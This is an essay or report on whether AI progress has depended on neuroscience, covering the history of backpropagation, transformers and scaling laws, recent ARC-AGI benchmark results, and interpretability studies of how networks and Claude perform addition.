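In experience replay, a program stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly. DeepMind made the technique famous with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. A network that learns from the moments of a game in order can become unstable because successive moments are very similar. To reduce this risk, DQN mixed old moments with new ones, which also let it learn more from each.

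Hassabis and colleagues say that theories about the brain's memory systems "directly inspired" the technique. According to one prominent theory, the hippocampus records single episodes quickly, and the neocortex learns slowly from many of them. During sleep, the hippocampus replays its activity and gradually passes the memories to the neocortex, so that new learning doesn't wipe out the old.

However, Long-Ji Lin of Carnegie Mellon University had already published the technique, under the same name, in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). Lin's simulated agents had to find food and avoid enemies. They remembered their experiences and repeatedly presented them to the learning algorithm, as if they were happening again. Lin wanted to speed up learning, because trial and error is slow and can be costly for a robot. He also wanted to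 refresh what the network had learned before it forgot. The best-known statement of the brain theory, by James McClelland and colleagues, appeared in 1995. Marr had suggested something similar in the early 1970s, but Lin justified his technique by how it helped the agents learn.

DeepMind's 2013 paper on its Atari program credited experience replay to Lin. The 2015 version in *Nature* also cited Lin, but it called the technique "biologically inspired" and cited research on the hippocampus. Both descriptions may be honest. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus before he founded DeepMind, and what he knew about it could have persuaded his team to retry a twenty-year-old technique. In that case, neuroscience usefully helped DeepMind choose an algorithm that somebody else had invented for other reasons, but nobody had to extract the algorithm from the brain.

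### Backpropagation

Most of today's AI would not exist without backpropagation. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, explained the problem it solved. A brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections, he said, so the basic problem for an artificial network is how to decide whether to strengthen or weaken each connection.

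The solution is the chain rule from calculus. Consider a network with one input x, two weights in a row and the output y = w₂w₁x. Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so that y = 6, and suppose the correct answer is 5. If we measure the error as E = ½(y − 5)², the chain rule tells us how quickly E grows as each weight increases:

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − 5) · w₁x = 1 × 2 = 2,
∂E/∂w₁ = (y − 5) · w₂x = 1 × 3 = 3.

Both numbers are positive, so the network should reduce both weights, and a small change to w₁ will make more difference than the same change to the other weight. In a network with many layers, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards, reusing the results from each layer for the one before it. This reuse saves enough computation to make adjusting billions of weights practical.

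Researchers did not discover this procedure by studying brains. The mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in computer calculations. Paul Werbos proposed using it to train models in his 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in the mid-1980s.

Neuroscience did influence the people who took up backpropagation. Hassabis and colleagues point out that the first to see what it meant for understanding intelligence were a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists working under the name of parallel distributed processing. What they knew about the brain made them doubt the prevailing view that intelligence consists of step-by-step logic. Hinton recalls that most AI researchers thought it was nonsense to expect a network with random starting connections to learn anything complicated.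 The brain gave him and his colleagues a reason to persist with networks when others had given up, but they still needed calculus to train one.

There is also reason to doubt that the brain uses the method. In the example, calculating the adjustment to w₁ requires the exact value of w₂. A neuron would need to receive error signals weighted by the strengths of connections further along the path, but ordinary synapses pass signals in only one direction. Science and Culture Today's *What Makes a Mind?* (2026) reports that Gaurav Suri and McClelland, in their 2025 book *The Emergent Mind*, say the brain can't use the learning method behind modern AI. McClelland helped lead the parallel distributed processing group, so he has no obvious motive to play down the resemblance between AI and the brain. Some researchers are still looking for a biological approximation to backpropagation, but even if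 they find one, engineers will have used the method for decades without knowing that the brain does something similar.

### The transformer

The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its main operation, called attention, lets each word in a text draw information from the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update word i, it scores every word j by multiplying the query of i with the key of j, number by number, and adding up the products. It then divides by the square root of d, the length of the lists, and turns the scores s into weights that sum to 1:

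sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

The new content for word i is the average of all the values, weighted by a. In "the vase fell off the shelf because it was crooked", suppose "it" scores 2 with "shelf" and 0 with "vase". If we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.88 for "shelf" and 0.12 for "vase", so most of the new content for "it" comes from "shelf".

Zador and colleagues trace this operation to the cortical principle that a brain must devote its limited resources to relevant inputs. Some earlier AI work did follow that principle closely. Hassabis and colleagues describe networks that took a series of "glimpses" of an image, as people do when they move their eyes, and saved computation by not processing every pixel. They also connect later forms of attention, which pick out items from a network's memory, to John Hopfield's 1982 model of how a network of neurons could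 recall a memory from part of its content.

But a standard transformer compares every word with every word available to it, rather than saving effort by looking at only part of its input. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that most cognitive neuroscientists wouldn't call this attention, because it measures how strongly pairs of words are related and doesn't adjust processing according to expectations or voluntary control. Most operations in a neural network multiply activities by stored connection strengths, but attention multiplies activities by other activities, which the essay calls awkward to do with neurons.

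Transformers replaced recurrent networks, a more brainlike design that reads a text one word at a time and carries an internal state forward, somewhat as a brain carries recent events in its ongoing activity. When a recurrent network is trained, the error signal has to travel back through every time step, and it often fades or grows out of control. Transformers avoid this by taking in all the words together and tagging each with its position. As with the shared weights of convolutional networks, engineers got better results by moving away from the biology.

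Attention of this type first appeared in a 2014 paper on machine translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published ten years later, Bahdanau recalled thinking of translation exercises at school, in which his gaze had moved back and forth between the two texts. He added that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. Bahdanau's hint came from watching himself do a task. It was a little like the spoken reports that Newell and Simon collected, and it required no knowledge of the visual cortex. The Stanford neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, in an article from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, argues that AI doesn't need to follow the latest findings about the brain to work well, and the article cites transformers as support.

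### The argument in 2026

*NeuroAI and Beyond* uses its history of AI to support a programme of research. It says that none of AI's major architectural ideas came from scaling up what existed before, and that industry scaled these ideas "but did not generate them". The claim about industry is wrong. Fukushima built the neocognitron at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, LeCun's digit reader came from AT&T Bell Laboratories, and the transformer came from Google.

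Six months later, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Singer, 2026) described the relationship differently. It is an interview with David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford. It agrees with *NeuroAI and Beyond* about the beginning of AI but describes the two fields as having taken "divergent paths" since then. According to the interview, AI should help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may yet reveal something useful to AI in the long term. The two sources therefore disagree mostly about what came after the founding ideas, especially the transformer, which *NeuroAI and Beyond* counts as part of the neuroscience lineage.

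The two sides used to agree more. Sussillo coauthored *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) with Anthony Zador and Terrence Sejnowski, who helped lead *NeuroAI and Beyond*. The 2022 paper called neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI. The journal version, published the following year, called it "an essential driver", in a passage that Gershman quotes as an example of the view he is questioning.

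In 2026, The Transmitter published *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, a citation analysis by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra. The analysis concludes that the link between the fields is real and gaining momentum but narrow, and that much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. Duarte writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles."

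Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page dispute this. One suggests that citations may underestimate the influence of neuroscience and that we should also follow the people who carried ideas between the fields. The careers of Hinton and Hassabis support this, since a citation count would miss most of what their interest in the brain led them to try. The other commentary points to design choices in current AI that parallel supposed properties of the brain, but a parallel is weak evidence of influence. For example, distributional reinforcement learning closely resembles the dopamine system, but its inventors didn't copy it from the brain. Some parallels are also too loose to tell us much. *Dropout* is a training technique that switches off random units so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Hassabis and colleagues connect it with the random firing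 of neurons, while The Transmitter's earlier essay connects it with synapses that fail to transmit.

None of these inventions began with someone working out how a brain performs a cognitive task and then programming the answer. This is evidence that AI's progress so far did not require such knowledge. Studying the brain may still speed up progress, since it gave researchers useful hints about how to arrange a network and good reasons to persevere with machine learning.

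*NeuroAI and Beyond* argues that the next steps will be different. It identifies three gaps in current AI: machines are poor at acting in the physical world, they stop learning once training ends, and they need too much energy and data. For each gap it proposes lessons from biology, such as designing a robot's body and controller together, or combining a fast memory with a slow one, as the hippocampus and neocortex seem to do. Most of these lessons concern how a brain learns and is organised, rather than the steps it follows in a particular task. Engineers may have the most to learn from biology about energy use, because cheap electricity has given them little reason to imitate the brain's efficiency. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, didn't adopt Gershman's suggestion that it limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, about what a brain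 uses.

The paper's best argument for its programme rests on new tools rather than on history. Neuroscientists now have a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain and probes that record from tens of thousands of neurons at once. Zador and colleagues write that these tools let them extract specific algorithmic insights from brains "for the first time". That is hard to reconcile with their opening claim that every earlier leap came from exactly this kind of insight. If the ability is new, the earlier leaps aren't evidence of how much it will contribute.

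## Can learning at scale reach human-level performance without that knowledge?

Sutton (2019), one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, made the best-known case for doing without the brain's procedures in *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin." He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computation during a single project, so building in what they know is the obvious way to get better results. A few years later, far more computation is available, and methods that can make use of it do better. He names two such methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

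### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Most computer chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game's structure into their programs, so that the programs would need to examine fewer moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible continuations. Sutton recalls that these researchers complained that people did not play chess this way. They had wanted a program that matched human thinking as well as human performance. Sutton slightly understates the role of human knowledge, however, because Deep Blue's engineers had worked with grandmasters on the formula that scored each position.

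Go followed about twenty years later. Programmers again put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and special features of the game. Search at scale worked better here too, combined with a value function (the V of temporal-difference learning) that programs learned by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger.

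For speech recognition, Sutton cites a competition that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Many entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unobserved states, each producing sounds with probabilities estimated from data. The statistical methods won out, and were later replaced by deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge and more computation.

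Early vision programs searched for edges, or described objects as generalised cylinders, tube-like shapes whose cross-section can vary along their length. Marr and Nishihara proposed that the brain represents a human body as an arrangement of such shapes. Later programs used SIFT features, hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Deep networks replaced all of these methods, and according to Sutton they keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

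Sutton chose these four cases himself, so they may not be representative, but the pattern still counts against anyone who expects hand-written task algorithms to win in the long run. It counts less against reverse-engineering the brain, because what researchers built into these programs was mostly expert knowledge and introspection, which Sutton calls "how we think we think". Hardly any of it came from procedures that neuroscientists had measured in a brain. A defender of the bottleneck argument can therefore say that the losing programs were built on the wrong theory of the mind, and that the right one would have done better.

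Sutton answers that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so nobody should expect a simple account of how we think about space, objects or other agents. If so, even the correct procedures would be too long to write down. But he doesn't show this, and the owl's method of locating sounds is a small-scale counterexample.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that the convolutional network, one of deep learning's most celebrated successes, contains a good deal of human design, since its shared filters build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton had already conceded convolution as an exception, so the two disagree mainly about how much it matters. Sutton also wants engineers to build in "meta-methods" that can make discoveries themselves. That still requires somebody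 to know a good learning algorithm, and his essay doesn't rule out that the brain has a better one.

### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton's essay is about the past. Scaling laws are an attempt to say in advance how much a given amount of computation will buy.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token. Its *loss* L measures how badly it does. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and L is the average over many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their final losses:

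L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable, and scaling cannot reduce the loss below it. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

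The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. We can use them to compare two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or about 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the two needed similar amounts of computation. The table shows the formula's predictions for both models, first with the original constants and then with the corrected ones discussed below. The figures are rounded.

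| Model and fit | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 2022 constants | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Gopher, corrected constants | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla, corrected constants | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data, not too few parameters. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its additional training data lowers the loss by more. When DeepMind tested both models, Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, as expected from the formula.

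The research group Epoch AI published the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind had made two mistakes in 2022. Its paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its fitting program also averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best values, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

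The main practical advice, to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, still held. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the budget grows. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalyzed the same chart and also found equal scaling, but with an uncertainty more than forty times wider than the 2022 paper had claimed.

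The formula is less good at forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on models trained with more computation than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap widened. This is a problem for anyone who wants to extend the curve to a future human-level system.

The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. With the corrected exponents, halving the size term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much text. Doing both takes about 49 times the computation. Data may run short before money does, since one of DeepMind's estimates is that training a model with a trillion parameters would take 26.5 trillion tokens. If scaling stalls for lack of text, our ignorance of the brain will not have been the bottleneck.

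### Lower prediction error is not human-level ability

The formula doesn't show when a model becomes as capable as a person. Comparing how well models and people predict text doesn't show it either, because models caught up with people at that task years ago.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess passages from the web one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, ended up near the average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who don't know how a model splits up words, and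 the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. Still, the models of that time were well ahead of people at next-token prediction, the one task they were trained on, but worse than people at answering questions and writing code.

One reason is that the loss is an average in which every token counts the same. A model can reduce it by learning how names are spelled or how legal notices usually end, while a serious reasoning error that affects only a few tokens barely raises it. Under the 2022 constants, moving from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 13.6% to 14.4%. But Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

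The link between loss and ability is also irregular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated, or showed no trend. Which of two training datasets looked better could depend on the text they used to measure loss. They acknowledge that better techniques may remove some of this unreliability.

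*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, cites a 2025 finding that loss does correspond to capability, even across different network designs, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. The two results can be reconciled. Two models with the same loss may perform alike, as Lourie and colleagues also accept, even if no one can predict how a model will perform at a loss that no model has yet reached. A forecast of human-level AI needs that prediction.

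A model can also achieve a low error without learning the skill it was meant to learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that good next-token predictors may still be poor planners. The problem is easiest to see in a simple maze where several corridors lead away from the start, none of them forks, and only one reaches the exit. Choosing the right corridor requires looking ahead, but every later step just follows the corridor. During ordinary training, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, so from the second step on it has already been shown which corridor to take. It can therefore get almost every token right by learning only to follow corridors, and may still choose a corridor at random when it has to solve a maze alone.

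The paper attributes this to the training objective, not the transformer, so it is a reason to doubt one way of training. AI companies have moved beyond that method by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards systems for completing whole tasks. Whether learning at scale can reach human level has to be judged by what these systems can do.

### The record on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, are designed to measure how well a system picks up unfamiliar skills, where memorised knowledge should be of little help. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The system gets no instructions and has to discover what its actions do and what counts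 as winning.

The best ARC-AGI-2 score in the ARC Prize Foundation's May 2025 paper was 3.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, though this is OpenAI's own figure. Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3. The best frontier model scored 0.50% around the benchmark's launch, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra.

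Many people saw a higher score, 99.9%, which ARC Prize published on the same day. The two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what it keeps from one turn to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which also came from the Standard harness.

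OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard harness. These results suggest that lost context caused much of the earlier failure, and that the models were better at working out the rules than their scores implied. But deciding what is worth remembering is also part of intelligence, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

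ARC Prize had also expected people to keep an advantage in *action efficiency*, or how few moves a player needs to solve a level. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So Astra learned from less experience within a new game than people did, although this comparison doesn't count the experience used to train it beforehand.

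The foundation said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike a new job or an unfamiliar city, the games are small and closed-ended, with deterministic rules. The Semi-Private games used for these scores are not public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised their solutions, but it could have practised on similar games.

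Even with these reservations, the results count against the strongest form of the bottleneck argument. In early 2026, people were still far better than machines at adapting to something new, and this seemed like a skill that machines would acquire only after somebody explained how people do it. The gap largely disappeared in six months, without any comparable advance in explaining the human ability. Newer models have since appeared, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate composite of tests, with a score of 65.

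### More computation or better algorithms?

These gains came from both more computation and better algorithms. If discoveries about the brain led to the better algorithms, the success of "scaling" would be partly due to neuroscience.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, collects estimates of growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, so the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Algorithmic efficiency improves when less computation is needed to reach the same level of performance. For image recognition, the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 network has fallen by a factor of about three each year. A more recent estimate for modern models is a factor of about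 six.

Because the factors multiply, we can compare them on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computation fourfold, algorithms contribute ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4), or about 44% of the total growth. If algorithms improve sixfold, their share is about 56%. On these figures, roughly half of the progress commonly attributed to scaling comes from better algorithms. The figures are all uncertain, however, and they measure how efficiently engineers can reach a level of performance that has already been achieved, which may not be a good guide to reaching a new one.

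The gains from better algorithms and from more computation may not be separable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They argue that most of the rest came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view, based on earlier work, that most of the improvement came from many small changes.

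The brain doesn't play much of a part in either account. The transformer was a step away from brainlike design, as the previous section explained. The small changes are harder to trace individually, but the Chinchilla project gives a fair sample of them. Besides rebalancing parameters and data, Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule for lowering the learning rate to the length of training, used a newer version of the optimiser, and stored a more precise copy of the weights. Engineers found these improvements by experimenting on networks. Neuroscience may have inspired some other improvements, and nobody seems to have counted how many, but the burden of proof is now on those who think the share is large.

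Some eminent researchers doubt that scaling alone will produce human-level AI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but quotes LeCun as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers." LeCun wants systems that learn models of how the world works, and most of the new companies in the article are looking for different ways to learn. Neither LeCun nor Sutskever is asking for the algorithms the brain uses to perform tasks.

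### A proof that learning cannot work

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) raise a much more radical objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to have proved that no method can learn human-like behaviour from data in a realistic amount of time, however good the hardware.

They imagine an engineer who can collect samples of human behaviour at will. Each sample pairs a situation s, such as a conversation so far, with something a person might do next. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

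Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε.

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour blindly, and ε is a small margin. The program can therefore be far worse than a person, as long as it beats guessing by a non-negligible amount. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They kept the requirement weak on purpose, so that a proof that the problem is hard would also cover more ambitious goals.

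The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast solution to this problem would also give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem theorists already believe to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you are given samples and a guarantee that either a short program fits them perfectly or no short program does better than chance, and you have to say which is true. Theorists have shown that this is NP-hard, which roughly means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists think none exists.

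Suppose an engineer had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. The program would beat chance if and only if a perfect program existed, so she would have solved a problem that almost certainly has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either, and that any AI systems that appear in the near future are at best "decoys".

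The steps are valid for the problem as they define it, but the way they connect that problem to human behaviour is flawed. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the samples come from. The reduction needs a method that works on any samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, including ones contrived to be as hard as possible. A method for building human-like AI only has to learn from human behaviour, which is full of regularities, and this may be possible even if no method can learn everything. Similarly, planning the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, yet companies routinely plan good routes.

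Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. The first is that nobody has defined "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. The second is that the proof would have to account for each learning system's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some kinds of solution over others, because a learner that would fail on almost every conceivable source of data might still succeed on the one we care about.

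The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get longer and more complicated. It is compatible with success at any particular size, so language models haven't refuted it by beating chance. But this also weakens it as a prediction, because engineers only need a method that works for situations of the size people actually deal with.

The proof would also be a problem for those who want to understand the brain first. Cognitive scientists, too, try to find a program that fits samples of human behaviour, and if that search is hopeless for a machine learning system with a data centre, it should be at least as hopeless for them. They would have to get most of their evidence from inside the brain.

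## When a machine matches human performance, does it use the human method?

Researchers can read and change every number inside a trained network, which they can't do with a brain. So when a network matches human performance on a task, they can try to find out whether it uses the human procedure. If it doesn't, the task can be done in more than one way, and the engineers didn't need the human one. If it does, training found the human procedure without the engineers having to know what it was. Either result counts against the claim that knowledge of the brain's procedures is necessary. But finding the same procedure in both would give some support to the milder claim that studying the brain is a quick route to AI, since it would suggest that the task has few good solutions and that the brain uses one of them.

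### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete algorithm that a small transformer had learned for modular addition. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Their version used the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised those and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all of the unseen pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

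The network had learned to treat each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using a standard trigonometric identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

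One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. This network relied on five: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at k = 14, but −0.99 at k = 35 and −0.42 at k = 52. If we add the five scores with equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by *ablation*, removing part of a network and measuring the effect. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse. Removing all the other frequencies improved the predictions, cutting the loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy didn't change. A wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to pass all these tests.

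Other networks have learned related solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same use of trigonometry in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that adds numbers presented as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network doing modular multiplication turns it into addition by working with exponents, as a slide rule does. For example, if we count modulo 7, then 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5, and 2 × 6 is also 5. Modular multiplication had seemed to need a messier method because analysts were looking for the wrong kind of pattern.

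People don't knowingly add this way. If asked what time it will be six hours after eight o'clock, most would count forward from eight, or add the numbers and subtract twelve.

### The same representation with different steps

Two systems can represent numbers the same way and still add them by different steps. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found this in networks very similar to Nanda's. All of them place numbers on a circle, but some add the angles (the Clock algorithm) while others use a different method (the Pizza algorithm).

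A Pizza network takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and so does the midpoint of 9 and 5. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 7 and 1, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The network then has to rely on other frequencies. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

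McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the only candidate that appears in every set.

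Whether the two kinds of network use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed our description is, and the same is true when we compare a machine with a person. If the description is vague enough, every system that adds numbers uses the same method, so claiming that two systems use the same process means little unless we specify which steps have to match.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

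Claude learned to add mostly by predicting text, without being trained specifically to do so. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one version, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "36+59=". They trained a second, more readable network to reproduce the model's activity in terms of *features*, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then tracked how the features influenced one another.

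The model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining roughly 36 with roughly 60 to get roughly 92. Another found the last digit using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. The researchers found nothing like the schoolbook method of carrying.

To check this, they suppressed individual features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit path intact. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, when by the same logic it should have answered 92.

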